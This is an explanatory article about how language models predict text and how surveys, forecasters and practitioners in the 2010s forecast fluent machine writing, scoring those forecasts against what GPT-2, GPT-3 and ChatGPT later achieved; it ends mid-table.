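# Forecasts of Fluent Machine-Written Language Before GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

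## What language models do and how well they wrote in the 2010s

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text, given the words so far. Most current models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers have long used language models as parts of other products. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) lists speech recognition, machine translation, spelling correction and touch-screen keyboards as uses. Between 2019 and 2023 the company OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, language models that could write coherent paragraphs, then whole essays, and then hold conversations with the public on almost any subject.

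Many specialists had thought this approach would not lead to much progress. All the GPT models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Quanta Magazine later interviewed 19 language researchers about those years. R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled that members of his research team asked in the summer of 2017 whether they should look into transformers, and everyone concluded that they were "just a flash in the pan". Sam Bowman, then at New York University, said people generally assumed that transformers would not get much better than BERT, a 2018 Google model, without new breakthroughs.

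Recollections like these may exaggerate the surprise because they come after the event, so a poll from the time is better evidence. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers that 327 active language researchers gave in May and June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, given far more computing power and data, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Half thought that some problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax or word senses. The 17% figure doesn't measure how many researchers expected ChatGPT, since someone could reject so sweeping a claim and still expect a good chatbot.

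### Predicting the next word

Given the fragment *She poured the coffee into a*, a language model might assign a probability of 0.50 to *cup*, 0.30 to *mug* and 0.05 to *bowl*, with the remaining 0.15 spread over every other word in its vocabulary. (The numbers here are invented.) The program then draws a word at random in these proportions. If it draws *mug*, it adds that word to the fragment and computes new probabilities for what comes next, perhaps 0.40 for *and*, 0.25 for a full stop and 0.02 for *of*. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of text.

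Engineers train the model on existing text, where the next word is known. The model's penalty is larger when it gave that word a lower probability. If the next word is *mug*, the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.2. If it is *bowl*, the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the average penalty, called the loss. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

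The same step, repeated, covers texts of any length. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, give the standard identity, in which *w*₁ to *w*ₜ are the words of a text in order:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

This factorization is exact, so a next-word predictor is not mathematically limited to short texts. A model with the right probability at every step would produce essays as coherent as the ones people write. In practice, the later factors of the product are difficult because they depend on hundreds or thousands of earlier words. How much of that earlier text a model can use has therefore mattered a great deal.

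### Counting words, recurrent networks and transformers

The oldest language models still in use in the 2010s were n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting word sequences in their training text. With n = 5, a model estimates the chance of *mug* after *the coffee into a* by dividing the number of times the five-word sequence occurs by the number of times the four-word sequence does. Words further back have no effect. Increasing n soon becomes impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and most of the sensible ones never appear even in a vast collection of text. Engineers fill the gaps with estimates from shorter sequences.

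Training n-gram models on more text improved them, but they still used only four words of context, too few to write a coherent story. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 workshop at which Franz Och of Google showed a visibly shaken audience that machine translation kept improving as the language model's training text grew past a trillion words. By 2007, Google's researchers were using 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Saphra and colleagues note that the n-gram models of that era were rarely products in themselves. They helped translation systems choose the more natural of two candidate sentences.

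Recurrent neural networks, which researchers favoured from about 2011 to 2017, have no fixed window. The network takes in one word or character at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as a running summary of everything so far. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the simplest version of the update:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W*ₕₕ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₓₕ *x*ₜ)

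Here *x*ₜ is the new input, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old summary, and training sets the two tables of numbers *W*. The first word of a book can in principle still influence the last, but everything read so far has to fit into a list of fixed length, and each new word partly overwrites that list. Most researchers used a variant called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which holds on to information better.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much earlier text an LSTM uses by altering that text and checking how much worse the model's predictions became. Removing everything more than about 200 tokens back made almost no difference, and this figure stayed the same when they changed the size of the network. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference either, but replacing them with unrelated words did. Beyond two or three sentences, then, the network used earlier text as a rough indication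 of topic and did not distinguish *the dog bit the man* from *the man bit the dog*. The training collections were small, at about one and two million tokens, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

A transformer uses an operation called attention instead of a running summary. At each step, it weighs the earlier tokens in its window by their relevance to the current position and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. It can therefore use a name from a page ago as easily as the previous word. Text outside the window has no influence. GPT-3's window holds 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

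### What machine text looked like around 2015

Karpathy published his post in May 2015 together with code that let anyone train a small recurrent network to produce text character by character. He trained one network, with about 3.5 million parameters, on roughly a million characters of the investor Paul Graham's essays about startups. The sample in the post begins "The surprised in investors weren't going to raise money" and ends "if you have to act the big company too."

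The sample's spelling and apostrophes are nearly faultless, and a footnote mark appears in a plausible place. The grammar holds for four or five words at a time before one clause turns into another. The subject is fundraising throughout, but no sentence follows from the one before. When Karpathy set the program to choose the most likely character almost every time, instead of drawing one at random, it endlessly repeated "they were all the same thing that was a startup". A larger network, which he trained on Shakespeare, produced plausible verse for speakers with plausible names, but the speakers did not answer one another. Another, trained on Wikipedia, correctly opened and closed brackets around the names of places and treaties that do not exist.

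By the standards of the day, people were right to admire this, since the network had started with no English. Karpathy's post went viral, as Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg called the results "very impressive" and pointed his readers to them before making his own argument.

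Google's best recurrent networks wrote much better sentences a year later. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained theirs on about 0.8 billion words and cut the best perplexity on a standard test from 51.3 to 30.0. A 5-gram counting model scored 67.6 on the same test. They printed their samples without picking the good ones, though they dropped short and politically incorrect sentences, and most would pass in a newspaper. The samples include a claim that "coffee and cacao products can do no harm on the body", a sentence about a football match at Stamford Bridge, and a quotation from an eBay statement on copyright.

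Some of that incoherence came from the training text. The benchmark presented its sentences in shuffled order, so a network could not learn how one sentence follows from another. The best single network was close to GPT-2 in size, with 1.04 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, but 0.82 billion of them were in the last layer, which only turns the network's state into scores for a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. Anyone who judged by published samples in 2016 could reasonably expect good sentences soon and good pages much later. They could not tell from the samples that the shuffling had caused part of the gap in quality between sentences and pages.

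### The GPT models

GPT-2 was a transformer trained on text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI showed passages by the model that stayed coherent for a page or more. It also acknowledged that the model produced reasonable samples only about half the time on familiar topics, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it was concerned about misuse. GPT-3 had nearly the same design but was more than a hundred times larger.

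| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes, from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens: filtered web crawl (60%), pages linked from Reddit (22%), books (16%), Wikipedia (3%); shares rounded |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Not published | Not published |
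| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not published | Public internet data and licensed data; amount not published |

The lower half of the table has gaps partly because OpenAI chose not to disclose GPT-4's size, computing power or data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as the reasons. Any statement about how much larger GPT-4 was than GPT-3 is therefore a guess. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds documentation of the later models even more fragmented.

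OpenAI describes GPT-4 as a transformer that it pretrained to predict the next token and then trained further on human feedback. It also trained ChatGPT further to follow requests and hold a conversation. GPT-4's exam results were strong but uneven. It scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored near the 10th, but it got 2 out of 5 on both of the American Advanced Placement exams in English, the same as GPT-3.5.

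### How to compare a forecast with what happened

Some forecasters gave a date. A survey may describe a task, called a milestone, ask each respondent for the year by which a machine is as likely as not to have done it, and report the median answer. Once people agree that a machine has done the task, the median forecast can be compared with the year it first did so. A single milestone reached early is weak evidence that the forecast was too cautious, since a person who gives even odds by 2030 also gives a fair chance of it happening sooner. If most milestones on a long list are reached early, the group was probably too cautious.

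Others claimed that some things were impossible for a word predictor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), wrote that predicting words was enough for high fluency and modest coherence, but not to "hold a real conversation". One clear counterexample would refute this, so people tend to argue over whether exchanges with ChatGPT count as real conversations, and whether a model with further training on human feedback still counts as a word predictor.

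Some predictions are about which methods will work, often with no date attached. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that training on text alone seemed to be reaching diminishing returns, and that models would need other input, such as vision, to learn the remaining aspects of meaning. Part of their evidence was LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Models of 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters had all scored within a few points of one another, below 68%. Brown and colleagues responded to an earlier, more strongly worded version of this argument with GPT-3, which scored 76%, or 86% when given a few worked examples. In the revised paper, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues acknowledged that the gain was impressive but kept their thesis, which one test score does not refute because it is about meaning.

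Marcus described GPT-2's performance accurately. When he gave it two trophies on a table and added another, it produced a total of five. His advice to consider investing in different approaches held up less well, because GPT-3 came out the same year with nearly the same design and much more training text. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas, who led a reading group on the transformer paper when it was new, sees his own record as similarly mixed. He told Quanta Magazine that he still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he had not foreseen how well it would work with enough data.

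## Dated forecasts from expert surveys and forecasting sites

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the most detailed dated forecasts from before GPT-2. In May and June 2016, Grace's team invited all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, to take a survey, and 352 (21%) replied. The respondents worked across all of machine learning, so many had no particular expertise in language.

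Grace and colleagues listed 32 tasks and gave each respondent four of them at random. One was to write an essay for a high-school history class, on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution, that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism check. Another was to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Some tasks were to do better than an expert with internet access at answering simple factual questions, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, or open-ended ones, such as why lights dim when a microwave is turned on. For questions with no settled answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor, the machine only had to give good answers. Other tasks included writing readable Python code for simple jobs like sorting a list, translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, and serving telephone banking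 customers as well as human staff do.

Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By this definition, a task first demonstrated in December was probably feasible some months earlier.

### Two dates for the same essay

The abstract of the 2017 paper gives 2026 as the forecast date for AI writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded the forecasts. For the essay he used 2023, another date from the same survey, and concluded that the experts had been exactly right.

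Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms of the question led to different dates, although they should have led to the same ones. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a page by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, lists the median answers to each form separately. For the essay, the median answer from people who gave years was a 50% chance within 7 years, or by 2023. The median answers from people who gave chances were 25% within 10 years and 50% within 20 years, or by 2036.

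Alexander's dates are the median answers of the people who gave years. The paper combines both groups. Its authors fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's three answers, showing how likely that person thought it that the task would be feasible within *t* years. They then averaged the curves of all *N* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*

The published date is the point at which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5. For the essay that is 9.6 years after the survey, or 2026.

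Averaging the curves can also shift the forecast date. For the Python task, the median answers in both groups give even odds at ten years, but the combined figure is 8.2 years, because a few extreme answers can move an average of curves but not a median. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reworked the 2023 round of the same survey and found that the type of curve made little difference, while the choice between averages and medians could matter a good deal.

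The 2023 date is a weaker basis for praise than it seems, because it rests on the answers of about 20 of the 42 people who considered the essay, and the other 20 or so were much more cautious. Nobody has established whether asking for dates or asking for chances produces better forecasts. People who give chances usually imply later dates, but not always. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the two forms on ten tasks and found that asking for chances gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

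The table lists both versions of the 2016 dates, the dates from a repeat survey in 2022, and the verdicts Alexander's judges gave in June 2023.

| Task | 2016, people who gave years | 2016, combined | 2016, chance by 2026 | 2022, as Alexander gives it | Judged done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2024 | 50% | 2025 | 2021 |
| Simple factual questions | 2021 | 2023 | 50% | 2026–27 | 2022 |
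| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 40% | 2032 | 2022 |
| High-school essay | 2023 | 2026 | 25% | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translation | 2023 | 2024 | 50% | 2027 | Not yet |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2024 | 40% | 2027 | Not yet |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 | 2049 | 1% | 2032 | Not yet |

By the dates of the respondents who gave years, machines did three of the five completed tasks four or five years early, wrote the essay on time and answered simple factual questions a year late. By the combined dates, which are the fairer test because they use everyone's answers, all five came one to four years early. On that test, the researchers of 2016 were somewhat too cautious about language, though far less surprised than the public was by ChatGPT.

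### Two scorings from 2023

Across all 32 tasks, Alexander counted six that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, and called the overall forecast "just right". His table actually shows six early and seven or eight late, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts. The early tasks include writing Python code, answering open-ended questions and questions with no settled answer, and explaining a program's moves in a computer game. The late ones include StarCraft, Angry Birds, half of the old Atari games and folding laundry. The totals look balanced because the researchers were too cautious about language and too hopeful about games and robots.

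Levermore, who had scored the same forecasts three months earlier, found the same split. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been done, with a range of 7 to 15 to allow for uncertainty, while the researchers' answers implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, which Levermore later corrected to 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long.

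Both of these favourable scorings use only the respondents who estimated years. Levermore left out those who estimated probabilities because their shortest horizon, ten years, would not end until 2026.

That decade has now ended, and their record on language is worse. The median chances for the eight tasks in the table add up to about three, so this half of the group expected roughly three of them to be feasible by the middle of 2026. Machines had done five by June 2023, according to Alexander's judges. Translation would be a sixth, and a reader who commented on Levermore's scoring counted it as done in 2023 after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Adding up medians is a rough method, and eight tasks are few. Still, the people who gave chances put only 25% on a machine writing the essay within a decade, and one did so in less than seven years.

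### The 2022 panel

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and the same definition of an expert. About 740 researchers answered, including 45 who had taken part in 2016. Alexander found that this time nine tasks came earlier than the median forecast and none came late. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success that early.

The lack of late tasks means little, because Alexander was writing in June 2023 and the earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any task was 2024. The nine early tasks are better evidence, and they are of different kinds.

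Machines had done three of the tasks before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the panel expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. It also expected machines to write Python code and pass a test of sorting unfamiliar images in 2025, although Alexander's judges dated both achievements to 2021. Some respondents may have assumed that questions about tasks machines could already do referred to harder versions.

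That excuse does not work for the five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had put the three kinds of question answering, explaining moves in a computer game and learning to sort long lists of numbers between four and ten years away. These forecasts were even further off than Alexander allowed, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the tasks already met that definition when the researchers answered, and the right answer was zero years.

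The essay makes nine. The panel expected it in 2025, and the judges dated it to 2023.

The panel was not much better at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. The order predicted in 2016 had been of some use. When Levermore randomly shuffled that year's forecasts among the tasks, the Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.31.

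### A fixed distance from the present, or lenient judges

Researchers who knew about GPT-3 did worse than those who had never seen GPT-2. Alexander suggests this is because many respondents have no worked-out view of a task and pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. They might say "about six years away" for something hard but not impossible, whatever the year. Such a person would answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If a machine can first do the task in 2023, the earlier answer is off by one year and the later one by five, although the person used the same rule both times.

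This idea can be tested by comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The forecast dates would stay the same if respondents kept to a calendar year, and would move six years later if they kept to a fixed number of years ahead. Alexander found that the date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two.

The language tasks in the table also have a median shift of three years, but the shifts vary considerably. Researchers put questions with no settled answer ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. Their estimates went from 5 years away to 4.5 for simple factual questions, from 6 to 5 for telephone banking, and from 7 to 5 for translation. These four tasks thus stayed roughly the same distance away. Estimates for other tasks moved much closer, from seven years away to three for the essay, from ten to five for open-ended questions, from ten to three for Python code, and from 30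 to 10 for the novel. On these tasks researchers had noticed the progress and shortened their estimates, but not by enough. Some of the movement may also be chance, since so few people answered each question in 2016.

The other possible explanation is that the judges were too generous, and they did have room for judgement. Levermore ruled in early 2023 that no machine had yet written the high-school essay. The reader who disagreed with him about translation was surprised by this ruling too, and called such essays a central use of ChatGPT. A strict judge could also have refused to count the factual questions as met, because their full wording requires the machine to find its answers on the internet and beat an expert who also has internet access.

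Judges differ in which tasks they count as achieved, as well as in strictness. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted only two of the 2016 tasks as achieved by the start of 2022: poker, and outplaying professional game testers on all Atari games, which it credited to a DeepMind program from 2020. Alexander's table also lists poker as achieved, but it lists the Atari task as still undone in 2023 and three other tasks as achieved in 2021.

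Lenient judging cannot explain why the 2022 panel did so much worse than the 2016 one, because Alexander applied nearly the same verdicts to both. It could explain part of the 2022 error. If ChatGPT's answers were not better than an expert's, the panel was less wrong about question answering than it seems. But lenient judging does not explain the error in the poker forecast, since two separate groups of graders agree that a machine had done the poker task in 2019. A fixed distance accounts for perhaps half of the pattern, and lenient judging for an unknown part of the rest.

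The next round of the survey shows the limits of the fixed-distance account. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If forecasts stayed a fixed distance ahead, every date would have moved about a year later in the fourteen months since the previous round. Instead, the average date for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier; 21 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. The researchers had seen the public success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and revised their answers in response. It is less clear why GPT-3 had not had the same effect on the 2022 panel. Perhaps fewer machine-learning researchers had used it themselves.

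The forecast dates for language tasks moved by different amounts. Among people who gave years, and leaving out the most extreme answers, Grace and colleagues found that the average date moved five years earlier for questions with no settled answer and a little over two years earlier for open-ended factual questions. The date for the essay moved by 1.2 years, which could be due to chance. In the same survey, 81% thought it likely or very likely that by 2043 some AI systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Grace and colleagues warn against treating such answers as reliable because the wording of the question has large effects. When they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, those who gave probabilities put a 50% chance 34 years away, and those who gave years put it 17 years away.

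### The novel

In 2016, researchers expected AI to take far longer to write a bestselling novel than to do any of the other language tasks. Researchers have since moved that forecast earlier by more than the forecast for any other language task.

| Survey | Date for the novel | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2046 | Median of people who gave years |
| 2016 | 2049 | Combined date in the 2017 paper |
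| 2016 | 2059 | Same answers, recalculated by Zhang and colleagues |
| 2019 | 2034 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2032 | Alexander |
| 2022 | About 2038 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | About 2030 | The Decoder |

The three dates for 2016 come from the same 27 people, so a change in opinion can be measured only by comparing figures produced by the same method. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers, most of them in September and October 2019, and used one calculation for both years. The date fell from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. Opinion probably shifted by more than 25 years, because the 2019 survey asked a harder question: when a machine would have achieved the task in public, not merely when it would be feasible.

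That change came after GPT-2 and before GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the progress of transformers, and the timing fits, although each task in their survey drew only about 36 forecasts. A further drop followed ChatGPT. In The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, the date moves from about 2038 in the 2022 survey to about 2030 in the 2023 one. (Alexander's 2032 for the 2022 panel is probably earlier because he again used only the people who gave years.)

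All of these dates are still in the future as of December 2026, so no forecast for the novel has been missed. It is hard to tell whether machines have already reached the milestone early. Alexander describes the task as writing a novel that becomes a bestseller, and his judges had not accepted it as achieved in June 2023. The original wording is looser, requiring only that a laboratory be able to produce, within a year, a book good enough to reach the list. A machine could meet that standard without any machine-written book ever appearing on the list, because sales also depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing. A poor book could also sell as a curiosity. Blind tests, in which readers guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text, measure quality more directly than sales do.

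The respondents who gave probabilities in 2016 saw a 1% chance that AI would write the novel by 2026 and a 25% chance by 2036. The dates given by later respondents suggest that most researchers now think the 1% was too low, regardless of how the task is finally judged.

### Forecasters who compete, and a calculated date

Machine-learning researchers are experts in the subject but not in forecasting. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, scores users on their predictions of thousands of events once the outcomes are known. Its headline forecast gives more weight to users who have been right before.

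One of its most popular questions asks when a single AI system will be able to pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The system must also explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Winograd schemas measure the ability to interpret ambiguous sentences, using pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to.

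According to Alexander's history of the question, the forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and dropped sharply again around April 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it. Most users who explained the 2022 drop attributed it to PaLM, a Google language model that was no more advanced in design than GPT-3 but was trained with far more computing power. Its results matched earlier predictions of how much a larger model would improve. One user wrote that progress no longer depended on theoretical breakthroughs, and that Google could now improve performance by buying more chips.

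The Metaculus forecasters changed their minds shortly before the researchers in the 2022 survey estimated that ChatGPT's abilities were four to ten years away. So the information needed for a better forecast was public that summer, and some people had understood it. Metaculus users still might not have given better dates for the survey's tasks, because their question requires one system to do everything on the list. Its date depends on whichever part takes longest, and a machine could write excellent essays for years while still failing at a video game.

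The forecast also changed a lot. Alexander points out that if the 2023 estimate was right, the one from three years earlier was 25 years off. He also cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across all the questions, but by only 0.88 points on those about AI, which may have been harder. Forecasts of scores on fixed tests, such as those made in 2021, depend less on a judge's opinion than forecasts about a Turing test or a bestselling novel.

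Ajeya Cotra, of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date instead of polling people for one. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a machine as capable as a human brain, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her median date for AI that can do everything people can was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040. By Alexander's count, one and a half of her four reasons for the change were that GPT models had turned out more impressive than she expected. Her calculation used total computing power and gave no separate date for essays or conversation, so nobody could have learned from it that fluent language would arrive so far ahead of other human abilities.

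## Coherent long text: what was expected and what arrived

Survey respondents could give a date for a machine-written essay without naming the obstacles to it. People who built writing programs in the 2010s had to be more specific, and they kept having trouble with length. A sentence only has to be grammatical and make sense. A story also has to keep its characters and events consistent over hundreds of words, so that a sailor who loses a hand in the first chapter doesn't have both hands in the ninth, and its plot needs a direction.

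Small errors also accumulate. Suppose each sentence a program writes has an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of contradicting something earlier. The probability that a text of *n* sentences has no contradictions is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for a ten-sentence news item, 67% for a forty-sentence essay, and less than one in a billion trillion for a novel of 5,000 sentences. To have even odds of finishing the novel without a contradiction, the program could contradict itself only once in about 7,200 sentences. A language model also has to build on its own mistakes, because a wrong name for the sailor's ship becomes part of the text it has to continue.

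### Sports reports from templates

The most dependable machine-written articles of the early 2010s came from programs that did not predict words. In 2009 Kristian Hammond and Larry Birnbaum, computer scientists at Northwestern University, taught a class in which students built Stats Monkey, a program that took about 12 seconds to turn a baseball game's statistics into an article with a headline and a photo. The two professors then founded Narrative Science to sell the technology.

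Blackman (2012), in *What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?*, reprints Wired magazine's description of the method. Engineers first wrote rules for each subject, such as that the team with the most runs wins a baseball game. The software then searched the data for an "angle", such as a comeback or one player's outstanding day. If a single play raised a team's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the software could treat it as the turning point. Staff journalists had already written templates and vocabulary, and the software filled them in.

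In effect, Narrative Science left people to solve the problem of keeping long text coherent. A journalist decided each article's structure in advance, so it couldn't stray off topic, and its facts were as accurate as the data. Levy's Wired article, *Can an Algorithm Write a Better News Story Than a Human Reporter?* (2012), quotes a report on a children's game that begins "Friona fell 10-8 to Boys Ranch in five innings on Monday". Narrative Science produced nearly 400,000 of these reports in 2011. Parents did not want to read about their children's dropped catches, so the company had the software leave them out.

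The method needed plenty of numbers and a predictable kind of article, so in practice it was used for sport and finance. Columbia Journalism Review's guide to automated journalism reproduces a software-written report on Apple's earnings from January 2015 and calls it "a bit technical and boring" but complete.

Neural networks were expected to write more varied prose than templates, but at first they were less accurate. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) had networks write documents from tables of data and found the results fluent but not convincingly human. Simple templates beat the networks on some measures. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) compares sample sports reports. The template reports agree with the scores throughout, while those by Wiseman's network contradict the scores and repeat themselves. A network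 that first chose which facts to report, and in what order, made fewer contradictions and repeated itself less.

### Hammond's two forecasts

Hammond expected far more from his technology than sports reports. In 2011 he told the New York Times that in five years a computer program would win a Pulitzer Prize. "I'll be damned if it's not our technology," he added, as quoted in Northwestern Engineering's *Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science Featured in New York Times*. The interview appeared in September, according to Popular Science's *Robot Journalist Will Snag Pulitzer By 2016, Predicts Robot-Journalist Programmer* (2011), so the five years ended in September 2016.

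At a conference the same year, Levy asked Hammond what share of news computers would write in 15 years, by 2026. Hammond tried to avoid the question, then answered "More than 90 percent." He thought reporters would keep their jobs while computers added a vast number of cheap stories about events that no journalist covered. Big Think's headline, *In 15 Years, Machines Will Do 90% of Journalism*, makes his answer sound like a forecast that machines would replace reporters.

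The Pulitzer forecast failed. Northwestern Engineering's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science* reprints a February 2016 article in which Hammond still calls the prize a goal, but a more distant one. By then most of the company's 70 customers were businesses such as banks and consultancies, which wanted written explanations of their figures. Someone else had predicted that a computer would win a Pulitzer within 20 years. Hammond had rejected that as too slow, but the 20-year period still has several years left.

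His other forecast has now come due, and for newspapers, at least, 90% was far too high. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied detection software to 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The software flagged roughly 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher shares in small local papers and on topics such as the weather. But Hammond's total also included stories no newspaper would print, such as the 1.5 million Little League reports that Narrative Science was expected to write in 2012. The software was designed to detect language models' prose, so it may also miss stories made by filling in templates. Nobody seems to have measured the computer-written share of everything Hammond counted.

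### Planning a story before writing it

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin of Facebook wrote in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) that neural networks could already handle sentences but that "accurately modeling several paragraphs is an open problem". They attributed the difficulty partly to word-by-word prediction, which they thought kept a model from planning explicitly. Their program therefore wrote a one-sentence premise first and then a story based on it. For training, they collected 303,358 stories that members of a Reddit forum had written in response to one another's premises.

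Networks trained in the usual way made little use of the premise. The last few words of a text usually predict the next one much better than a premise from two paragraphs back, so training mostly strengthened the network's use of nearby words. Fan and colleagues addressed this by training one network, freezing it, and training a second on top of it, which could improve on the first mainly by using the premise. In a separate test of planning, judges compared 400 pairs of stories and preferred the ones that started from a premise by two to one. The researchers limited the program's stories to 150 words to make judging easier, while the human stories averaged 734 words.

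The same team's *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2019) used more detailed planning. The program first laid out the story's actions with a placeholder for each character, then wrote the sentences, and filled in the names last. This made the characters and events more coherent in stories of several hundred words.

That paper came out in February 2019, the same month as GPT-2, which generated text without a separate plan. OpenAI did use a simpler technique from the 2018 paper. Fan's program drew each word only from the ten most likely candidates. This makes loops like the one in Karpathy's startup text less likely, and it also excludes rare words odd enough to make the rest of the story incoherent.

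### Predicting the last word of a passage

Results on LAMBADA, the test that Bisk and colleagues used as evidence of diminishing returns, show how quickly models improved at using earlier text. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) presents passages of about 75 words from unpublished novels, and the task is to guess the last word of each. In one passage, Julia tells a reluctant man that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the *camera*, which is the word to be guessed. From that sentence alone, *stairs* or *money* would be just as reasonable a guess.

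The researchers kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed its last word after reading the rest, and if nobody in a further group of up to ten could guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 survived. Before recruiting any people, they had removed every passage whose last word an existing language model assigned even a small probability.

None of the language models they tested got more than 1% right. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage did better, at 7.3%, because almost half of the answers are names. The models were reasonable by the standards of 2016, since the best of them guessed 22% of the last words in ordinary passages from the same novels. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that their filter guaranteed such models would fail, but wrote that they would be surprised if minor changes to the models led to human-level scores. They suspected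 that a successful model would need a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about what was in it.

| System | Year | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model at launch | 2016 | 0.1% |
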